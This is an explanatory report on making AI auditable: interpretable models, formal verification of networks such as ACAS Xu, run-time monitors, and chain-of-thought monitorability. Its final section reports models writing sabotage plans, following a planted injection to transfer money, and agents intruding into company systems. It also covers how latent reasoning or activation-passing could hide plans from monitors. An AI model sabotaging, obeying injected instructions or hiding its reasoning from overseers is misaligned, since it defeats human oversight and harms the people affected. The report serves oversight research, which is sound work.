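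The case also shows a problem with Rudin's stricter rule. Removing the asthma effect should make a model slightly less accurate on the old records, because the effect was real in those records. If a regulator used that data to compare a repaired readable model with an unrepaired black box, the black box could score higher because it kept the asthma effect, its most dangerous error. "Equally accurate" would have to mean equally accurate in the intended use, which is much harder to measure.

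Reading a graph also takes knowledge that the graph does not contain. A doctor had to recognise that the asthma curve pointed the wrong way, and there may be no doctor who knows what to expect from a less familiar measurement. Caruana and colleagues saw risk jump at around age 67 and again at around 86. They suggested retirement as a possible reason for the first jump but could not tell whether the second was real. They warn that the curves show correlations, not causes, and that some would change after retraining with an input added or removed. If asthma were removed, for example, the curve for chronic lung disease might reflect part of its effect.

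### When readable models grow too large

The same paper describes a second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It uses 3,956 inputs and has more than 4,000 terms. An auditor who spent one minute on each term's graph would need about 70 hours, and would probably not remember the first graphs by the end. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by their effect on a particular patient. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. One patient's high predicted risk came mainly from frequent recent hospital stays, and another's from a series of cancer drugs.

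This helps the doctor, who is considering one patient, more than the certifier, who must judge the whole model. A term that matters for only a few patients may never appear near the top of any list the certifier inspects, and in another dataset those could be the patients whose risk the model gets wrong, as happened with asthmatics.

A regulator could respond by limiting size. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a measure of "decision complexity" for comparing different kinds of model. It is the number of nodes in a decision tree or across all the trees in a forest, and the number of connections in a neural network. A forest of 500 trees with 31 nodes each would score 15,500, even though a person can read any one of its trees. The measure is easy to check but rough, since ten graphs of familiar medical tests may be easier to understand than five of obscure ones. Rudin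 cites the finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, which would put the limit on full understanding far below 56 graphs.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's rules would have little effect if readable models were usually much less accurate. Experiments can measure the gap in practice, but Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect a small one. Her argument starts from the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin, ε, of the best model's error.

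*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set, the set of models about as accurate as the best one, should contain simple models. Models can be represented as points in a space, with similar models close together. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, and the Rashomon set is big enough to hold four separate balls of radius δ, then each ball contains at least one simple model. The set therefore contains at least four simple models that are about as accurate as the best complex one.

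Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the size of the set of about equally good models depends mainly on noise. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes, so no model can predict every case. A very flexible model will fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new patients, so its builders have to restrict it, and many of the restricted models turn out about equally good. Rudin quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on test data.

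The argument does not prove that every problem has a readable solution. The assumption about distance can fail, and a mathematically simple model, such as a polynomial of lower degree, may still mean nothing to a doctor. The simple model may also be hard to find. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that a regulator could use as a rough guide. If boosted trees, neural networks, logistic regression and other methods all perform similarly on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple, accurate model is more likely to exist. A company could run that comparison before committing to a black box.

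The argument applies less well to problems with little noise. Rudin says the Rashomon effect may be weaker when the input determines the answer. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. She acknowledges that enormously complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. The theory therefore supports using readable models to predict whether a patient will die or a cable will fail, but it offers much less support for requiring them in a camera system that finds runways.

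### Which questions have quick answers

People disagree about what is easy to read, so some researchers have looked for a definition that does not depend on the reader. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how long a computer would need, in the worst case, to answer particular questions about a model's decision. It compares decision trees, linear models (which add up weighted inputs and check the total against a threshold) and ReLU networks. In the table, "fast" means the time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the model. "Hard" means no method is fast in every case, under standard assumptions in computer science.

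| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

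An auditor might ask any of these four questions. The answer to the second could show whether a person's age and address alone were enough for a refusal. For a linear model, a program can answer the first by ranking the inputs by how much each supports the decision and changing the strongest ones first. This does not work for a network, because the effect of one input depends on the others. ReLU neurons can also imitate the basic operations of logic. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − x) performs NOT, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A network can therefore encode any logic puzzle, so a method that answered these questions quickly for every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

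The results broadly support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks, but whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is hard even for a tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They consider only yes-or-no inputs and the worst case, and a real network may be easier to analyse than the worst one. A tree with a million nodes, which nobody could read, would also count as "fast" in their sense.

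Additive models are less straightforward than their graphs suggest. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that most of these questions can be answered quickly if the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. If small neural networks or boosted trees produce the curves, the questions become hard to answer for inputs that can take any value. Caruana and colleagues used boosted trees because splines missed detail and were less accurate. Many of the questions become quick to answer again when each input has only a few possible values. A designer could therefore make an additive model easier to audit by sorting ages into bands, though this would probably make it less accurate.

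### Images and the problem of meaningful inputs

All these designs need inputs that are individually meaningful. An additive model of an X-ray would have one graph for each pixel, and a radiologist couldn't judge whether a graph was reasonable because the same pixel may show bone in one patient and background in another. Written language has a similar problem, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. For images, researchers have mostly left the first part of the network opaque and made the last part readable.

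Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, with a list of numbers for each patch. The next layer holds ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a training photograph. For every prototype, the network finds the most similar patch in the new photograph and scores the similarity. The last layer computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species.

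In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for similarity to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With those weights and only these two prototypes, the total score would be 3.954 − 0.72 = 3.23 for the clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 − 1.98 = −0.53 for the Brewer's sparrow.

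An auditor can look through the prototypes before anyone uses the system. If a prototype for a tumour was actually a ruler that doctors had placed beside the skin, the auditor would find a fault that might not show up in accuracy figures. A saliency map may show that a standard network responded to the ruler in one image, but the network has no list of prototypes to inspect.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype-based models, explains that their claim to be interpretable depends on three conditions: a simple last layer, decisions based only on the prototypes, and prototypes that show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third is less certain because the network measures similarity between its internal numbers, not between pictures as people see them. It may match two patches by colour while a person assumes it matched them by the shape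 of the beak. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses a second method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes, which brings back the separate explanation that the design was meant to avoid.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model explains its predictions with named concepts instead of the pictures ProtoPNet uses. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes one trained to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. Its first part scores ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and its second part uses only those scores to grade the disease from 0 to 3. Designers can turn any image network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict its concept.

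An auditor can measure how accurately the model recognises each finding, and a radiologist can correct its mistakes. If the model has mistaken a mark on the film for a bone spur, the radiologist changes that score and the grade updates. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections using values from radiologists' labels. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. A separate program can try to estimate the same findings from a standard network's internal activity, but in this study its estimates were less accurate, and there was no clear way to change one finding alone.

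The main practical drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training images. The more serious objection is leakage, where a concept's score carries information beyond the concept. The second part of the model may then rely on information that the concept's name does not describe.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to say whether a digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true answer to both concepts was always "no". The second part of the model should then have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The concept scores were probabilities, so a digit that looked a little like a 4 got a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a digit that looked nothing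 like one. The second part had learned to use those small differences. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow, which would be 19 percentage points here.

A doctor who saw a high score for "bone spur" next to a severe grade could therefore misunderstand why the model gave that grade. Correcting the scores can also fail to improve the grades. When Koh and colleagues trained a model that gave the concepts very little weight, replacing its scores with the true values made its grades slightly worse. The same risk applies to the retinal system in Ward and Habli's assurance case. Its tissue map is faithful by definition only if the second network receives exactly what the clinicians see, without extra detail from probabilities.

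One remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that such a model by definition cannot leak. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), switching to yes-or-no concepts brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks where the concepts carried no useful information. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about an image; twenty such concepts allow more than a million combinations.

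*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for keeping some leakage, meaning information that passes through the bottleneck in addition to the listed concepts. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that cannot represent scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. Without leakage, such a model loses accuracy and people may stop using it. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model so that it still gives good answers when a person corrects all its concepts, and reports that such a model can leak without losing accuracy or the ability to respond to corrections.

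*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a related test, which measures how much a model's accuracy rises when it is given correct concept values and falls when it is given false ones. If the model bypasses its concepts, its accuracy should change less. An auditor could run this test without studying any weights, but a leaky model of the kind Espinosa Zarlenga recommends might pass it. Passing may be enough for a radiologist who wants corrections to work. An accident investigator who needs the full reason for a decision would find the yes-or-no version more useful, even if it were less accurate.

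## The case for networks whose behaviour can be proved

Readable models are hardest to build for raw data such as camera images, which many networks in aircraft and vehicles have to use. In any case, engineers in aviation and control often want to know what a component will do in every situation it may meet, and they can accept one that nobody can read if somebody has proved that its behaviour is safe. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that people cannot reason by hand about large networks, so computers have to check them.

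Their test case was ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had earlier tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even with no failures, those tests would support only the claim that it fails fewer than about two times per million encounters, and only in encounters like the simulated ones. Formal verification aims either to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a given range or to find an input that violates it.

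### How a proof works

Suppose a tiny network helps to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its input, x, is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. Its output is the size of the steering correction in degrees. The network, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, has two ReLU neurons, a and b:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), output = a + b

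An auditor wants to know that the correction stays below 1.5 degrees whenever the aircraft is within a metre of the line. Testing can't settle this alone, because there are endlessly many values of x. A verification program could proceed as follows:

1. **State the property.** For every x from −1 to 1, a + b is less than 1.5.
2. **Carry the input range through the neurons.** Since x lies between −1 and 1 and a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, a lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning puts b between 0 and 1.
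3. **Carry those ranges to the output.** The sum lies between 0 and 2. Because 2 is more than 1.5, the program has not yet proved the property.
4. **Split the problem.** If x is zero or more, b is 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and the output again lies between 0 and 1. Both cases stay below 1.5, so the property holds.

The bound of 2 was loose because the program treated the neurons as independent. Neuron a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and neuron b reaches 1 only when x is −1, so they can never both be 1. The error can grow in a deep network because every layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

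Newer tools keep track of how each neuron depends on the input by bounding it with straight lines. When x is between −1 and 1, a is never more than (1 + x)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the program adds the two bounds, x cancels and the total is 1, so it proves the property without splitting. In most networks the terms don't cancel so neatly, so tools still have to split. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, combine line bounds with splitting.

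### Why large networks are hard

In the worst case, a verification program must consider the on and off cases of every ReLU neuron separately, and for 300 neurons the number of combinations has 91 digits. Katz and colleagues state that the problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method can quickly find an input that breaks the property, or rule one out, for every network, although anyone can quickly check a given input by running the network on it.

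The reason, which also underlies Barceló and colleagues' results, is that a ReLU network can encode any logic puzzle. One set of problems in the competition consists of 100 random logic puzzles rewritten as small networks. An input that breaks the property for one of these networks is a solution to its puzzle.

NP-completeness does not set a fixed limit on the size of network that can be verified, because many neurons stay on or off across the whole input range and the program never has to split on them. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough for the bounds to settle the rest. The amount of computation depends mostly on how many neurons remain undecided, which depends on the network's size, how it was trained and the width of the input range.

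A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but more neurons are undecided, which makes proofs harder. Two networks can therefore pass the same tests even though an auditor can prove much more about one of them. A rule would have to address design, not only results, to distinguish them.

### Designing a network for proof

The simplest choice is a piecewise-linear activation function, such as the ReLU, because each split then leaves an easier, linear problem. Transformers are harder to verify because attention involves curved functions. The team that entered two image transformers in the competition cut them to two or three layers and replaced one standard operation to make verification manageable.

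Designers can also arrange neurons to suit a particular method of proof. A two-level lattice network computes several linear functions of its inputs, takes the smallest value within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those. To check that the output never exceeds a limit, a program needs only one easy calculation per group, to find whether any input makes every function in the group exceed the limit. Five tools settled all 32 lattice problems in the 2026 competition, although these networks had only two inputs.

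**Monotonicity** means that the output can move in only one direction as an input rises. A network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, for example, should not predict a longer life because a sensor shows more wear. Designers can guarantee a rising output by using ReLU neurons and banning negative weights, because this stops any neuron's output from falling when an input rises. Proving that the output stays below a limit then takes a single run of the network, since the highest output in any range comes from the highest inputs. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, did not restrict its part-life networks in this way and had the competition's tools check them for monotonicity and other properties. The properties held in 45 of the 62 problems and failed in the other 17.

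**Bounded sensitivity** limits how quickly the output can change. A network's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y. The taxiing network has a constant of 1, so a sensor error of 0.1 metres can change the correction by at most 0.1 degrees. A known constant can also turn tests into proof. If an engineer tests the network every 0.02 metres, every other input in the range is within 0.01 metres of a tested one, so its output is within 0.01 degrees of a tested output. This becomes impractical with many inputs, because 100 test values for each of five inputs already make ten billion combinations.

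Finding the exact constant of a large network is hard, so engineers often bound it by multiplying together a limit for each layer. For the taxiing network this gives 2, twice the true value, because the method again ignores that the two neurons never rise together. Engineers can keep the product small by limiting the weights during training.

**Certified training** trains a network so that its behaviour is easier to prove. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce both the error on each example and an upper bound on the error for all inputs close to it, which usually reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. For 66% of the test photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255, which is less than 1% of the full scale. A wider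 network got slightly more photographs right, but the tool could prove the same for only 60% and ran out of time more than twice as often.

### ACAS Xu

The developers of ACAS Xu computed a table that scored each possible manoeuvre in each situation. The table was more than 2 gigabytes, too large for the computers in existing aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how neural networks could replace the table, and reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

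The version that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Together they need less than 3 megabytes. The system picks a network according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft could be at the same altitude. That network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

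Katz and colleagues tested ten properties with their program, Reluplex. These are five of them:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks; out of time on 4 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
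| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |

Reluplex took about 110 hours to complete the proofs in the first row. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, finding that 139 properties held and 47 did not. Tools can therefore now readily prove or disprove such properties of the original developers' networks.

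The proofs do not show that the system prevents collisions, because each one covers a single piece of advice, while a drone receives new advice every second and moves in between. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the networks together with the aircraft's motion, assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with all advice and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, and worked backwards to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance while following the system's advice.

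Bak and Tran usually found such a path in less than a minute. In one case the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into danger. Random simulation was much worse at finding these failures. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 failures on average, and 150 million produced none in which the drone flew faster than 453 feet per second, while Bak and Tran found one at 882 feet per second.

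They also proved a version of the system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. In this version, the measurements are rounded before they reach the network. This limits the number of different inputs the network can receive, so a computer can run it on all the relevant ones instead of analysing its neurons. The method works for any architecture, but only if there are few enough measurements to round, so it suits a handful of speeds and angles much better than a camera image.

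In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five networks with the tables they were meant to imitate. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92% to 99% of situations that were clear of conflict, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because these tables divide the time to lost vertical separation into ten values while the networks use nine, so the networks may have learned from another version.

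Boniol and colleagues also compressed the tables without using a network. Their diagrams are made up of yes-or-no questions, like a decision tree, but merge branches that lead to the same results. The five diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each and give exactly the same advice as the tables. They leave out the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once. For a single intruder, they weaken the case for using a network, much as Rudin thinks an equally accurate readable model would.

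### What the tools can handle now

The table gives the 2026 results for α,β-CROWN on six sets of problems. The parameters are mostly weights.

| Networks | Parameters | Properties proved | Properties shown false | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
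| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet the tool solved every VGG16 problem. The properties concerned small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, so most neurons were probably fixed as active or inactive from the start. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of distance, speed and angle. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a tool "can verify networks with 138 million parameters" unless they also know which property it verified.

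An auditor also has to trust the tool. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. On the image transformers, a tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Act had made ten errors on other problems, and this test was unlikely to expose a false proof because its organisers had removed most properties known to be false. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. A regulator that accepted proofs as evidence would have good reason to require the same.

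### Monitors and fallbacks

Engineers can also prove the behaviour of the system around the network instead of the network itself. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach, the simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a much simpler controller, which engineers have verified, can take over. A run-time monitor selects which one controls the machine.

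The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and its fallback can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the drone travels another metre between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at least 11 metres from the boundary. If the network could speed the drone up between checks, that distance would have to be larger.

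Engineers then prove that the fallback can keep the drone safe from any state the monitor accepts, and that the monitor always keeps the drone in those states. As long as the drone starts in such a state, it stays safe whatever the network does. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the builder can use any architecture and retrain the network without repeating the proof.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published this approach in 2017 as F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, an EASA and Daedalean report by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), also includes run-time monitoring in its safety assessment of a network that spots other aircraft. The monitor must detect camera images unlike those the network was developed for.

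The approach depends on having a safe fallback. A delivery drone can often stop and hover, but an airliner can't. Using the fallback may also sacrifice much of the network's intended benefit. For ACAS Xu, engineers have proposed keeping the parts of the original table that cover cases where the networks are unreliable. Boniol and colleagues estimate that this raises the memory needed to replace one table from 0.5 megabytes to at least 65 megabytes.

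Perception is harder still. A monitor can measure the distance to a boundary, but if a camera network misses a person, the monitor may have nothing to react to unless another sensor detects them. For software agents, the monitor can check proposed actions. For example, a program could check an agent's instruction to a power grid against the safe limits of each line before carrying it out. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) found that formal verification and run-time monitoring are still rarely used together in agents for power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks.

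### Properties that nobody can write down

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only what someone has specified. An engineer can write "the distance is less than 500 feet" as a formula, but nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula could replace the network that a car uses to find pedestrians.

Researchers usually prove something narrower. They take a photograph labelled by a person and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of it. This rules out some surprising failures but does not cover a pedestrian in a different coat or place. Even a slight camera movement can be difficult to cover. One set of problems in the competition involved checking whether a network would still recognise objects in a room after the camera moved, and typical movements were a hundredth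 of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Another method makes the property easy to write down by adding a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers. In one example, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tool checks that the combined system estimates that distance correctly. However, the proof covers only scenes the generator can draw, and somebody still has to show that these represent real roads.

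Proofs about language classifiers raise similar problems. Researchers tested classifiers that recognise medical questions or questions about whether a chatbot is human. They reworded sentences without changing their meaning, used a language model to turn each version into a point (a list of numbers), and drew the smallest box around each group of points. Verification tools then tried to prove that a small classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. They proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and showed that the other 662 were false. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a failure there may not matter. The proofs also don't cover the language model, which could place a new wording outside the box.

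Probabilistic requirements cause further difficulty. NASA's FRET tool turns structured English sentences into logical formulas and checks whether any system could satisfy all of them. Brat noted in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* that FRET would need an extension to handle probabilistic requirements for learned components, such as "detect 99.9% of aircraft within two kilometres". Another NASA tool, Prophecy, looks for likely rules in a trained network and then tries to prove them. People then don't have to guess the rules, but they still have to decide whether each one is desirable.

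Specifications can also be wrong when the inputs are simple. When Reluplex found that "clear of conflict" could be the worst option for a distant intruder, the researchers decided this was acceptable because the networks were designed to favour their previous advice. The rule about turning strong right also fails in two of the tables that Boniol and colleagues examined, both for drones already told to turn right. Perhaps those drones no longer need a strong turn, in which case the rule is too broad. Otherwise the tables are wrong, so a network that copied them perfectly would be wrong too.

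Proofs about ordinary software have traditionally taken experts years of work. The proof for one operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write some proofs of this kind for a separate program to check, so the expert work needed is falling. AI is also helping to build tools for proving how networks behave. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition with no wrong answers, was "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had AI write the code.

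Software engineers can often state what they want to prove, for example that a program never reads memory it should not. A similar proof about the code that runs a network would show that the code multiplies the weights correctly, but not that the network recognises pedestrians. Making proofs easier to produce should help more with monitors and fallback controllers, which are ordinary software with requirements that engineers can write down.

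## The case for keeping AI reasoning in readable text

Formal verification and run-time monitors both need a precisely specified property, and nobody can write a formula for "this agent is not planning to deceive its operators". But language-model agents often write out their plans before they act, and a second program can read those plans as they appear. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have written things like "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In the second case, the model was following an instruction that an attacker had planted in its input. A monitor that checked only the transfer might have classified it as an ordinary payment.

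In 2026, agents running inside OpenAI broke into computer systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to OpenAI itself. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them, but the monitor was not running. OpenAI was judging its own tool after the event, but its statement still explains why some researchers want developers to keep using architectures in which difficult reasoning has to appear as text. This constraint is looser than requiring readable models or small verified networks, because it leaves the layers opaque and restricts only the routes that information can take between them.

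### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

When a transformer produces a token, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down. The bottom layer can use a result from the top layer only after the model has written a token and read it back on the next run. However long a 60-layer model runs, it therefore can't carry out a chain of steps longer than 60 layers allow without writing out intermediate results.

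A transformer can do a vast amount of work in parallel within those layers, so the limit matters only for work that has to happen in order. Adding 1,024 numbers does not, because a computer can add them in pairs, add the 512 results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. But in planning, each step may depend on how the previous one turned out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, draws on a computer science result that, under widely held assumptions, some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved in a small number of sequential steps, even if a huge number of processors share the work. Planning when actions have uncertain outcomes is one of these problems.

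Korbak and colleagues build their argument on this limit. They think many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, would require long planning. If so, part of the plan would have to appear in the text. People can usually read that text because developers first train models to predict human writing, so models tend to use words roughly as people do.

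A model may also write out its reasoning when it does not need to. This habit helps monitors, but further training could gradually remove it, and a model might stop after learning that someone is reading. A model cannot stop if it needs the writing to do the task. A rule on architecture would preserve this need but would not directly preserve the habit.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument. The architecture ensures that some of the reasoning for a hard task is in the text, but the incriminating part could be elsewhere, or the model could use words in ways that nobody can decode. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, such as deleting a hospital's records, which an agent with the right permissions could do with one command. As models learn to do more reasoning within their layers, they need text for fewer tasks, even if the architecture stays the same.

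### Designs that bypass the text

Developers have a reason to look for alternatives to reasoning in text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys about 17 bits of information, while the list of numbers behind that choice may have 8,192 entries of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits. In a standard transformer, only the chosen token is fed back to the bottom layer. A model that fed back the whole list might reason more efficiently.

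A looped transformer sends each token through some or all of its layers several times before it writes anything. In latent reasoning, the model doesn't write out its reasoning steps. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the numbers from the model's top layer into its bottom layer as if they were the next token, and can repeat this many times before producing a word. Another design, abstract chain of thought, writes tokens that are new symbols with no connection to human language.

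Some designs, such as the full-bandwidth transformer proposed in August 2026, write ordinary text while also passing internal numbers back. An auditor could read pages of fluent English from such a model without learning that it had a second channel. To establish that a model depends on its chain of thought, an auditor therefore needs to know something about the architecture as well as read the text.

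A model could also save its activations at the end of one task and load them at the start of another, giving it a memory that nobody can read. Agents could send each other activations instead of English messages. Even if each agent were an ordinary transformer, a group of them could then work out a plan together without writing it down.

Davies and Bearman found no leading commercial model confirmed to use latent reasoning, although press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has looped layers.

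### Measuring how much a model can work out unseen

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth as a way to compare these designs. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers and produces one. Some points in the circuit count as readable, such as the tokens the model writes. An unreadable path is one that avoids all of these points, which gives opaque serial depth an exact definition:

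opaque serial depth = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute the same function, of the longest unreadable path in C

The definition uses the minimum because a program can always include needless steps, which should not count. It also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise an impossibly large lookup table of precomputed answers would make any model look shallow.

The worked example is a network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes two steps. Each neuron in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights in parallel (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies the ReLU (one step). The output neuron multiplies and adds in the same way, which takes three steps and brings the total to nine.

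Finding the true minimum for a large model is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on it. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. They also published a program that calculates such limits in seconds. Its results are about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand, but it needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it before training.

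They left open what should count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a more specific standard, which their organisation, Redwood Research, first published in September 2026. A point in the computation is readable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model learned to produce output there by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
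2. Its output consists only of tokens whose meanings come from that training. Invented symbols and blends of several tokens do not qualify.
3. Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Without the third condition, a developer could get around the readability requirement by converting a latent-reasoning model's internal numbers into English words after every step and back into numbers before the next. The words would encode the numbers without describing the reasoning.

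For a standard transformer, the Redwood version comes to roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token), S is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding in pairs, as with the 1,024 numbers above. The 17 covers smaller sums and single operations.

For a model with 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) processing a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

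| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Same model, four loops through all its layers per token | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| Same model, 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

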